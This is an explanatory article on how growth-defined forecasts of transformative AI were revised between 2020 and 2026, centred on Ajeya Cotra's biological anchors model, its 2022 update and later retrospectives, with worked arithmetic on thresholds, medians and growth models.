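# How growth-defined forecasts of transformative AI were revised, 2020 to 2026

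## What a growth-defined date measures

"Transformative AI" means AI that affects the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since 2020, some researchers and a larger number of amateur forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive. Some of them count AI as transformative when it makes, or could make, world output grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They revised their dates repeatedly between 2020 and 2026. News about AI explains some of the revisions. Others happened because forecasters changed their minds about economics, the date referred to something different, or different people were answering. A reader can't tell the reason for a revision from the old and new dates alone.

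The term "transformative AI" was in use before it was defined by economic growth. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes four definitions from 2016 to 2019, none of which includes a growth rate. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave the most quantitative definition, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but that threshold is a share of work rather than a growth rate.

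Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, supplied the growth rate in a 2020 draft report. The user nostramus quotes her reasoning in the background to a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution would have to raise growth to 20 or 30% a year.

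### Thirty per cent above the previous peak

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year, which is also the usual threshold in the forecasts that follow.

It is easier to grasp as a doubling time. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in

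$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 30% that comes to 2.6 years, and at 3% to about 23. A single year at the threshold would pack in nearly nine years of growth at today's pace, and ten such years would multiply output almost fourteenfold. Cotra used round figures when she explained her definition to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an episode of his interview podcast: the economy doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would cut that to two and a half. Taken literally, two and a half years means growth of 32%. The bottom of her range, 20%, gives a doubling in 3.8 years. The gap matters a little, because someone who forecasts 30% has chosen the demanding end of the range that she started from, and a steadily accelerating economy would pass 20% earlier.

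Current growth is far below any of these rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) had projected the same 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027. Since then, a war in the Middle East and a boom in AI investment have together changed these forecasts by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

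Most careful versions of the threshold compare a year's output with the highest output of any earlier year, not just the year before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require real GWP above 130% of its previous maximum so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Suppose output falls from 100 to 75, then climbs back to 98. The recovery year shows growth of almost 31%, but the world is still poorer than when it started. Under the peak rule, output has to pass 130. In an economy that grows every year, the two methods agree because the previous year is always the peak.

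People also use this rule to settle bets and forecasting questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that real GWP will not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043, and Metaculus users forecast the outcome in *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, gives the example that if the record is $100 trillion, the next year's output must exceed $130 trillion after inflation, based on figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or a similarly reputable body.

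Not every growth bet uses this threshold. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. These four-to-one odds imply a probability of 20%. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level of any quarter a year or more earlier. Using the earlier peak as the baseline excludes a rebound like the one after Covid. Only humans count as persons, even if official population statistics later include others. Because the bet covers one country, measures output per person and uses half the usual growth rate, comparing its 20% with a probability of 30% growth in GWP doesn't show which group is more optimistic.

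### A potential or an outcome

Under Cotra's definition, the software must be able to cause a tenfold acceleration in growth *if people used it everywhere that it would be profitable to use it*. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that she meant systems that would speed growth up tenfold if their makers simply sold them on a free market. The makers might instead use the systems for military advantage, for example, and then the growth might never fully occur.

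Cotra's date is therefore for when AI could accelerate growth, while Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) is about when growth actually accelerates. If governments forbade most uses of a transformative system in 2040 and growth stayed at 3%, Cotra's event would have happened but the Metaculus event would not, so a date for one does not refute a date for the other. Both can be called forecasts of growth-defined transformative AI, meaning AI whose arrival people date by a stated acceleration of GWP growth, actual or potential.

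In practice, Cotra calculated a proxy for the date of the transition. She told Filan that she used the time when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that, copied and deployed widely, would set off the transition. The real date might be earlier, she said, because a collection of specialised systems might be enough before any single model was, or later, because suitable data and training environments might still be missing when the computation became affordable.

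By the following year, Cotra's colleague Davidson had already left out the condition. He restates the definition as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, and he reasons that strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. That follows from "drives" but not from Cotra's wording, because growth could stay at 3% for a century if people had a powerful technology but tightly restricted its use.

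A forecast of AI's potential to raise growth is hard to score because official statistics don't measure potential. A forecast of actual growth can be scored, but the outcome depends on everything between an AI system and the national accounts, including the accounts themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu mean output as statistical agencies measure it, provided that the agencies work at least as well as those of today's richest economies, sample often enough and count new kinds of product. Those conditions would be demanding in an economy that doubles every two and a half years. Neither kind of date would capture the effect of an AI that shifted power between nations, or from people to machines, while output kept growing at 2%.

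### Capability, growth and the lag between them

A forecast of measured growth bundles several judgements together. The capability date, *C*, is the date at which AI can do the work that the forecast requires, whatever the economy then does. Let *G* be the first year in which growth crosses the threshold. The probability of fast growth by some year *T* is then

$$P(G \le T) = \sum_{c \le T} P(C = c)\; P(G \le T \mid C = c)$$

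The chance of AI-driven growth by *T* is a sum over every possible capability date *c* up to *T*. Each term is the chance that the capability arrives at *c* multiplied by the chance that growth then follows by *T*. The sum leaves out growth without AI, which could come from uploading human minds to computers, for example, a case Cotra mentions. Forecasts such as David Roodman's curve through long-run GWP implicitly include growth without AI. His curve gives even odds of 30% growth by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

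The last term in the formula itself has two parts. One is the conditional growth probability, *q*: the chance that growth crosses the threshold at all, given that the capability exists. The other is the lag, the time from the capability date to the first year above the threshold. If *F* is the probability that the lag is no longer than a given number of years, in those cases where growth does come, then

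$$P(G \le T \mid C = c) = q \times F(T - c)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability arrives in 2035 with probability 0.3, in 2045 with probability 0.3, and otherwise after 2050. Let *q* be 0.5, and let the lag be at most five years in half of the cases and at most fifteen in all of them. If the capability arrives in 2035, fifteen years will have passed by 2050, so this case contributes 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If it arrives in 2045, only five years will have passed, so this case contributes 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The chance of explosive growth by 2050 is therefore 0.225, compared with 0.30 if there were no lag.

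Metaculus users have forecast parts of this sum separately. The question about 130% of the previous peak corresponds to the left-hand side. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) comes close to *q*, but growth must reach 30% within fifteen years of human-level AI, so strictly the users are estimating *q* × *F*(15). The question by nostramus concerns the lag, with a threshold of 25%. One can't simply multiply the answers, because the questions use different thresholds and different kinds of AI.

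The meaning of *q* depends on which kind of AI *C* refers to. If *C* is the date of Cotra's transformative AI, the potential for tenfold growth is part of the definition, and *q* has to cover only whether people use the systems widely enough for the growth to appear. If *C* is the date of human-level AI, *q* must also cover whether such an AI could produce that much growth, which is what growth economists argue about. A person could consistently hold *q* to be 0.8 in the first sense and 0.4 in the second.

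### Dividing a revision between its causes

When a forecaster changes both parts at once, the change in the total has to be divided between AI and economics. Ignoring the lag for now, let *p* be the probability that the capability arrives by a given year, so that the probability of growth is *p* × *q*. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and *q* from 0.4 to 0.5. The product doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, which leaves an increase of 0.20 to divide between the two.

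It depends on which change one makes first. Raise *p* first and the product goes to 0.32, a gain of 0.12, and the new *q* adds the remaining 0.08. Start with *q* and the product goes to 0.25, a gain of 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for capability. The two answers differ by 0.03, which is the product of the two changes (0.3 × 0.1) and belongs to neither alone. A fair way out is to average over both orders:

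- capability: (0.12 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.135
- economics: (0.08 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.065

The parts add up to the full revision of 0.20. A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's old and new values, which gives 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for capability and 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 for economics. About two thirds of this revision came from capability. Averaging over orders also works with the lag as a third factor, but there are then six orders instead of two.

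The arithmetic divides up the number but does not identify the reasons behind it. If one result, such as a system carrying out research unaided, persuades a forecaster both that capable AI is closer and that growth is more likely to follow it, the calculation will attribute part of the effect to economics, even though all the news was about AI. Finding the reasons requires reading what the forecaster wrote.

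### Why growth medians jump

Many forecasters publish only a median, the date that they think equally likely to be too early or too late. (On Metaculus the community median is the same thing for the platform's combined forecast.) Medians behave oddly here. Ignore the lag and assume that *q* is the same for every capability date. The growth median is then the year *T* in which

$$q \times P(C \le T) = 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(C \le T) = \frac{0.5}{q}$$

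If *q* is 1, the growth median is the same as the capability median. If *q* is 0.8, the growth median is the date when the capability probability reaches 0.625. If *q* is 0.5, the capability would have to be certain by the median date. Below 0.5 there is no growth median, because the forecaster thinks explosive growth will probably never happen.

A model that is far too simple for a real forecast can still illustrate how this affects dates. In this model, the capability has a constant 4% chance of arriving each year until it does.

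| Conditional growth probability, *q* | Capability probability needed, 0.5/*q* | Years until the growth median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 44 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 59 |
| 0.52 | 0.96 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | never |

A slight fall in *q*, from 0.55 to 0.52, delays the median by 21 years, whereas the much larger fall from 1 to 0.8 delays it by seven. When *q* is near 0.5, the median lies far out in the tail of the capability distribution. Each extra year there adds very little probability, so the last few percentage points needed to reach the median take decades to accumulate.

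Over the same step from 0.55 to 0.52, the probability of explosive growth within 34 years falls only from 41% to 39%. The probability of explosive growth by a fixed year is therefore better than the median for comparing revisions, where a forecaster has published one. For the same reason, two people who agree completely about AI can publish median dates for explosive growth that are a generation apart.

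### Four sources of revision

New evidence about AI can move a growth-defined date by moving the capability date. This evidence could be a benchmark result, a new estimate of how much computation a system needs, or faster growth in spending on chips.

A growth-defined date can also move when economic assumptions change, even if assumptions about the AI stay the same. In a simple model from Erdil and Besiroglu, growth passes 30% if AI that does one worker's job costs less than a ceiling that depends on the economy's saving rate. They put the cost at about $15,000 per worker, and a saving rate of 20% is just enough. At a saving rate of 15%, the ceiling drops to about $10,000, so the same AI, available on the same date, no longer brings explosive growth. Assumptions about regulation, or about how quickly firms rebuild their operations around a new technology, affect *q* and the lag in a similar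 way.

Changes of definition are harder to spot. Sometimes the threshold moves, or a forecaster switches from forecasting when AI could accelerate growth to forecasting when it will. Other cases are less clear. When Cotra explained to the Future of Life Institute why her median had moved from 2050 to about 2040, she said that she had in some sense lowered her bar for what "transformative" means. Her threshold of a tenfold acceleration had not changed. But she had come to think that a narrower system, good at programming but slower than people at learning new things, might be enough to start that acceleration by speeding up AI research. Most of that change seems to be a new judgement about which AI would meet the old definition, not a new definition. A clean test would have the same person forecast under both definitions on the same day, but forecasters rarely do this.

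Finally, a community median depends on who is forecasting. It can shift even if no individual has changed their mind, because new people have joined or old ones have stopped updating. Medians on related questions diverge for the same reason. At one point the 114 forecasters on the 130% question had a median of January 2055, while the 52 on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* had a median of 11.3% for the fastest single year of the century. No one person could sensibly hold both views, since the second makes a 30% year before 2100 less likely than not. The second question's lack of a peak rule can't explain the gap, because counting rebounds could only raise the century's maximum. Even if the two readings come from different months, the most likely explanation is that different people were answering.

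## Ajeya Cotra's compute-based estimate and its updates

Cotra defined transformative AI by what it could do to growth, but she didn't forecast growth to get her dates. Her *Draft report on AI timelines*, released in September 2020, models how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford that much. People call this the biological anchors model because she based her guesses about the computation on brains and evolution.

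Cotra's draft runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, and shorter accounts tend to leave out its growth-based definition of transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *Biological Anchors* presents it as a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra did picture something close to that, an AI that could do almost any task a remote worker does, especially scientific research. But she was interested in such an AI because she thought it could speed up growth tenfold, and her model doesn't test whether it would.

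### How the model works

The model starts from the training requirement, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much more a transformative system would need, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. One was the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another was the computation performed by the brains of all the animals that have ever lived, because evolution took that much to produce the human brain.

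She gave more weight to the idea of training a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. For such a network, the training requirement *R* is

$$R = f \times h \times n$$

where *f* is the FLOP that the network performs per second, *n* is the number of data points it has to learn from, and *h* is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds that each data point takes. The seconds are subjective, meaning that they measure how long a person would take over the same stretch of work. A language model that guesses the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, so *h* is about one second. A system that has to master a new branch of mathematics before anyone can mark its work might need hours or weeks per data point.

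Suppose, for illustration, that the network performs $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second and needs 20 trillion data points. Training then takes $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP if the horizon is one second, and ten thousand times as much if it is about three hours. Cotra's median for the horizon was several hours, and she was very unsure of it.

Cotra's probability distribution over the training requirement was therefore wide. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of the weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She put about 80% on requirements that were large but not astronomical, which scaled-up versions of 2020 methods could meet.

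David Roodman, who had fitted the curve through long-run world output, reviewed an early draft in April 2020. His main criticism in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* concerns this "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors, which matters a lot for early dates. For example, if one anchor is centred on $10^{30}$ FLOP and another on $10^{36}$, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, averaging the two distributions gives a 19% chance that $10^{29}$ FLOP is enough. The usual Bayesian rule for two independent measurements of one quantity multiplies them instead, which gives a much narrower distribution and a chance of only 3%. Averaging is easier to defend if the anchors are rival theories, of which at most one is right, than if each holds some information about the same number.

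Cotra then estimated how fast the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, roughly every two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system, which might also need advances in several skills at once. She warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted the passage in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

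The other two trends concern money. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought $10^{17}$ FLOP of computation in 2020 and assumed that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also projected how much the most willing developer would spend on a single training run. She thought budgets could grow quickly while they were small, but would struggle to keep growing at that rate once a run cost tens of billions of dollars.

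If $S_t$ is that spending in year *t*, $D_t$ the FLOP per dollar and $A_t$ the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, then

$$P(\text{affordable by } t) = P(R \le S_t \times D_t \times A_t)$$

The product on the right is effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. If someone is willing to spend $10 billion, a dollar buys $10^{18}$ FLOP, and algorithms are ten times better, effective compute is $10^{29}$ FLOP. If a fifth of the distribution over *R* lies below $10^{29}$, the chance that training is affordable is 20%.

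Cotra's calculation does not model firms, workers or world output, so it does not estimate how likely growth is to follow once a transformative model is affordable to train, or how long that would take. She told Filan that she treated affordability as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Growth enters her forecast only through the definition of transformative AI.

### The revision of August 2022

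Under Cotra's 2020 model, transformative AI had about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and the median arrival date was about 2050. These figures were close to her own all-things-considered view. She chose 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance within twenty years was above 10%. In August 2022 she updated her personal estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

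| Arrival of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 35% | 25% |
| After 2050 or never | 50% | 40% |

Cotra summarised the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly something favours one hypothesis over another. It works on odds. A probability of 15% means odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 35% means odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.538. By Bayes' rule the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, so

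$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3.05$$

Cotra's revision roughly tripled her odds that transformative AI arrives by 2036. This implies that she considered whatever changed her mind about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her odds for 2050 rose from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of 1.5. The revision reflected further thinking as well as new observations, so the tripling can't be attributed to two years of AI news alone.

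The figures are also rough. They imply a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 and then only 1% a year in the 2040s, and several readers thought the drop too steep. Cotra answered that the early years fall within a boom in spending on computation, which can't continue indefinitely without a transformative system to pay for it. One reader agreed that spending had to slow, but pointed out that she would have to be very sure this would happen around 2040. Her estimate of 10% by around 2026 raised a similar problem, because it left only five percentage points for the four years to 2030. She conceded that 10% looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She expected all these numbers to be volatile.

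### Her reasons, in order of importance

Cotra listed seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly from most to least important. The first was a lower bar for "transformative". In 2020 she pictured AI automating science in general, which would accelerate technology by supplying vastly more scientists. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the other sciences. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year. A system that handles one field should be smaller than one that handles them all and easier to train on short tasks, so she lowered both *f* and *h*.

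This change moved the capability date to an earlier point in the chain and didn't depend on anything new happening in the world. Better AI, automated science and an expanding economy still have to follow, so some of the years taken off the capability date are added to the lag between that date and measured growth.

One reader objected that AI research depends heavily on computation as well as on people, and that the recent record scores had come from simple methods using massive computation. If waiting for computers took five of the ten years in Cotra's example, speeding up everything else tenfold would cut the total to five and a half years rather than one.

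Her next reason followed from the lower bar. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model would need to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently, as people do. Training that ability, called meta-learning, would mean giving the model many long learning tasks, and this had pushed her median horizon up to several hours. By 2022 she reported almost no evidence that meta-learning had come to require less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems needed it to speed up AI research.

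The third reason was that Cotra added a separate anchor to her model for "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor had spread *h* evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to a thousand, with a middle value of about 32 seconds. The new anchor used about one second, which cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 32. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten attributes to her, the lower requirement is met a little under three years sooner. She had known about this possibility in 2020, and gave it more weight after lowering her threshold for transformative AI.

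The fourth change was to an economic assumption. In the original model, spending, hardware and algorithms followed fixed trends regardless of what AI could do. Cotra now expected profitable AI to attract more investment in research, and early systems to do part of that research themselves. Tom Davidson later built this feedback into a full model of automation and growth. Cotra credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point, and also thanked him for discussing the first two changes with her.

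Cotra's fifth and sixth reasons were the first based on events in AI. The fifth was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale for two more years. This was a modest update, because she had already given scaling an 80% chance of being enough to produce transformative AI. For example, if one in five worlds where scaling eventually fails would have shown it by 2022, seeing no failure would raise 80% only to 83%. The sixth was that performance on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. Cotra wasn't sure how much this should count, partly because her model, which compared AI to brains, implied little about what AI should be able to do in 2022.

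Her last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, the product of two errors of 2.5 and one of 1.5. Correcting this raised the 2025 figure in her spreadsheet from $4.0 \times 10^{17}$ to $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar. The correction had a limited effect on her forecast because it changed the starting point but not the growth rate. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the trend makes up the difference in less than two years. Once spending levels off and only hardware and algorithms are still improving, that takes about four years.

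She also had reasons for later dates, which she considered much weaker. One was that companies had done less than she expected to sell language models for anything beyond novelty. Either the models were less impressive than they looked, or turning capability into economic impact was harder than she had believed. A reader suggested that large companies were instead holding models back for fear of embarrassment. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and by 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $4 billion, so slow commercialization soon stopped being a reason to expect later dates.

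The other came from the "Chinchilla" research of 2022, which found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, not as its 0.8 power. Cotra fixed the size by analogy with the brain, so more data per model meant a larger training requirement. Some readers thought the requirement should fall instead, because Chinchilla showed how to get better results from the same computation, which ought to bring AI closer. Both inferences are valid, but Cotra's holds the network's size constant, while the readers' holds its performance constant. Developers care about performance, so the readers' version is more natural unless the comparison with the brain deserves a great deal of trust.

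### How much of it was news about AI

Of the seven reasons for earlier dates, only continued scaling and the surprising benchmarks were new evidence about AI progress, and they ranked fifth and sixth. Because likelihood ratios multiply, each reason's share of the total can be measured by the logarithm of its ratio. If no reason counted for more than any ranked above it, the fifth and sixth together supplied at most roughly a third of the total. They would reach that maximum if the first six reasons counted equally and the seventh added nothing.

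If evidence accounted for a third of the update, measured in log odds, it would have multiplied the odds by 1.45 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to about 20%. Counting the hardware correction as evidence too raises this upper limit to 22%. Most of the rise to 35% must then have come from reconsidering the problem. This calculation ignores Cotra's reasons for later dates and treats a loose ranking as exact, but she also attributed most of the change to thinking and talking with people.

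The revision could still be reasonable. If the lower bar for transformative AI was right in 2022, it was also right in 2020, and Cotra just hadn't thought of it yet. But someone who already accepted the lower bar in 2020 had much less reason to revise their forecast.

### Later statements, mostly about other milestones

After 2022 Cotra kept giving dates, but the event changed.

| Date | Cotra's estimate | Milestone | Defined by growth? |
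|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Median about 2050 | Affordable training of AI that could raise growth tenfold | Yes, by potential growth |
| August 2022 | Median about 2040 | The same, with automated AI research as a sufficient start | Yes, by a longer chain |
| 2023 | 13 years, so about 2036 | AI able to automate 99% of remote jobs | No |
| 2025 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 | A weaker milestone than the one of 2020 | No |
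| January 2026 | 10% in 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | No |
| February 2026 | Probably the early 2030s | AI better than the best human experts at any remote task | No |

Cotra gave the 13-year estimate in an exchange with two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Automating 99% of remote jobs is close to what she had in mind in 2020 and harder than the automated AI research she accepted as sufficient in 2022. Her median for it was still about four years earlier than her 2022 median for transformative AI, and that gap probably understates how much her view of AI had changed, because the 2022 median was for an easier capability. However, the 2023 milestone is not defined in terms of growth.

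Cotra's 2025 probabilities were roughly five times as high as those from her original model, which gave about 5% by 2028, 9% by 2031 and 11% by 2032. Part of the gap reflects the weaker milestone used in 2025. However, the original model estimates when training becomes affordable, and a developer still has to build the system afterwards. Its probabilities for a completed system would therefore be lower, which would widen the gap.

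By 2026, Cotra was forecasting a series of increasingly demanding milestones. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated during 2026, 5% for AI that outperforms top experts across the board, and 2.5% for "self-sufficient" AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that February, she said she expected the expert-beating system in the early 2030s. It would do remote work in every field, from virology to software engineering, better than the best people in that field.

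In that interview, Cotra discussed growth as a consequence of such systems. She thought they might need a year or a couple of years to direct enough robots and factories to produce more chips and more of themselves without human labour. This is the closest she came to estimating a lag between such systems and 30% growth in GWP, but the period ends when machines can reproduce the whole supply chain, and growth might pass 30% before or after that. She also saw a good chance that by 2050 the world would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, but this forecast doesn't give a year for 30% growth.

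A story she told there shows why the milestone needs a clear definition. At a conference in New York, a moderator asked a panel of about ten whether AI that can do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands, but Cotra did not. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that something like AGI (artificial general intelligence) was already here. The vote made Cotra look like a sceptic, although she expected far more from AI than most of the people who voted yes.

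Soon after her January forecasts, Cotra revised her views again, this time clearly in response to evidence. She had joined METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human expert. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her predictions about software engineering for the whole of 2026 already felt much too conservative. This revision responded to AI progress faster and more directly than anything in the 2022 revision, but it concerned a programming benchmark, and she has not published a new median for the growth-defined event she forecast in 2020.

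### Which parameters failed

Six years later, Alexander compared the model's inputs with actual trends, using a review by John Crox that took its figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and on computation per dollar. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one by underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3.0. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model.

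These figures imply that Cotra expected physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year, while it actually grew 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the total error. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap to be closed as twelve orders of magnitude, and the time needed to close it can be calculated by assuming constant growth rates.

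| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Her physical rate, algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Her physical rate, Epoch's rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch's rates for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counted from 2020, the first row ends in 2042 and the last in 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, which fits her expectation that spending would slow down. As Alexander says, correcting the algorithms alone accounts for most of the ten-year difference between the two rows.

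He traces the mistake to the choice of evidence. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the most advanced models could still be improved a lot. Cotra then adjusted the published rate in the wrong direction. But the table shows that her adjustment accounts for only about four years of the error, and the estimate would have been well behind even with the unadjusted 16-month halving.

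This is good evidence about the inputs but much weaker evidence about the date. Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, which includes AI's feedback on research, so the result isn't simply a corrected version of Cotra's. Alexander finds it persuasive because it agrees with what informed people now expect for AGI, but that compares one forecast with another, and the milestone has changed from transformative AI to AGI. Nobody has yet trained a system that has been shown to be able to make the economy grow ten times as fast, so the training requirement, the most speculative part of Cotra's model, remains untested. Opinions about the trends have also varied widely. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a median of about 2090 from Cotra's model, using the median inputs from a tournament of skilled forecasters.

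Alexander's argument about horizons is less convincing. He argues that METR's results rule out the anchor measured in seconds, since AI already handles tasks that take people hours and hasn't become transformative. But METR measures the length of task that a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's *h* is the length of each data point in training. A model that learned from one-second predictions can do an hour's work, and Cotra said in 2020 that models with short training horizons might do a lot of useful work, especially if people broke long tasks into pieces. Alexander also plays down the choice of horizon because twelve orders of magnitude is such a large distance, but going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon (about thirty million seconds) accounts for seven and a half of them.

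Some early critics had noticed the model's weaknesses. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the continued fall in hardware prices, and mentioned in passing how little work had gone into the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought her overconfident because she used single values for the trends instead of distributions. His second point helps explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median, even though Cotra had said that she barely knew one of the inputs.

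Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the method. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant and argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks that no such paradigm has appeared but that Yudkowsky's conclusion about timing looks right. Doubts about the role of computation remain. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Cotra that he had seen no sign that more computation could make AI reliable without new ideas.

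A reader of the retrospective suggested instead that prevailing opinion may have largely determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that with a better estimate of algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else until the median again looked respectable. The reader found it suspicious that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, even though she said events had played a small part in it. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in setting the parameter that proved wrong, since she had found only one usable study, and that her other inputs were more or less correct.

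The reader replied that the 2022 list includes assumptions that Cotra could have chosen differently in 2020. A lower bar, shorter horizons and a GPT-N anchor were all available then, and each would have produced an earlier date without any change to the algorithmic trend. Cotra herself wrote in 2022 that a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a motive to revise too slowly, and that most of her friends already believed in short timelines, which pushed her the other way.

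## Estimates of growth once human-level AI exists

Cotra's model leaves open whether any AI could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review address that question by starting from economists' models of ordinary growth and dropping the assumption that machines can't replace people.

Davidson argues that AI that could replace workers would restore a feedback loop that sped up growth for most of history. New ideas let people produce more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so world output grew faster and faster. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. More output then made people richer without increasing their numbers, and income per person in the leading economies settled into growth of about 2% a year. With AI, more output could again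 lead to more workers, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems.

### When growth accelerates

Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output brings more of it. Machines are accumulable, and labour no longer is. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use for an economy where AI makes labour accumulable again, output is

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of everything that investment can buy, including AI workers. Doubling *K* multiplies output by $2^{\beta}$. Technology improves according to

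$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, and $I_A$ is spending on research. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra spending helps, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

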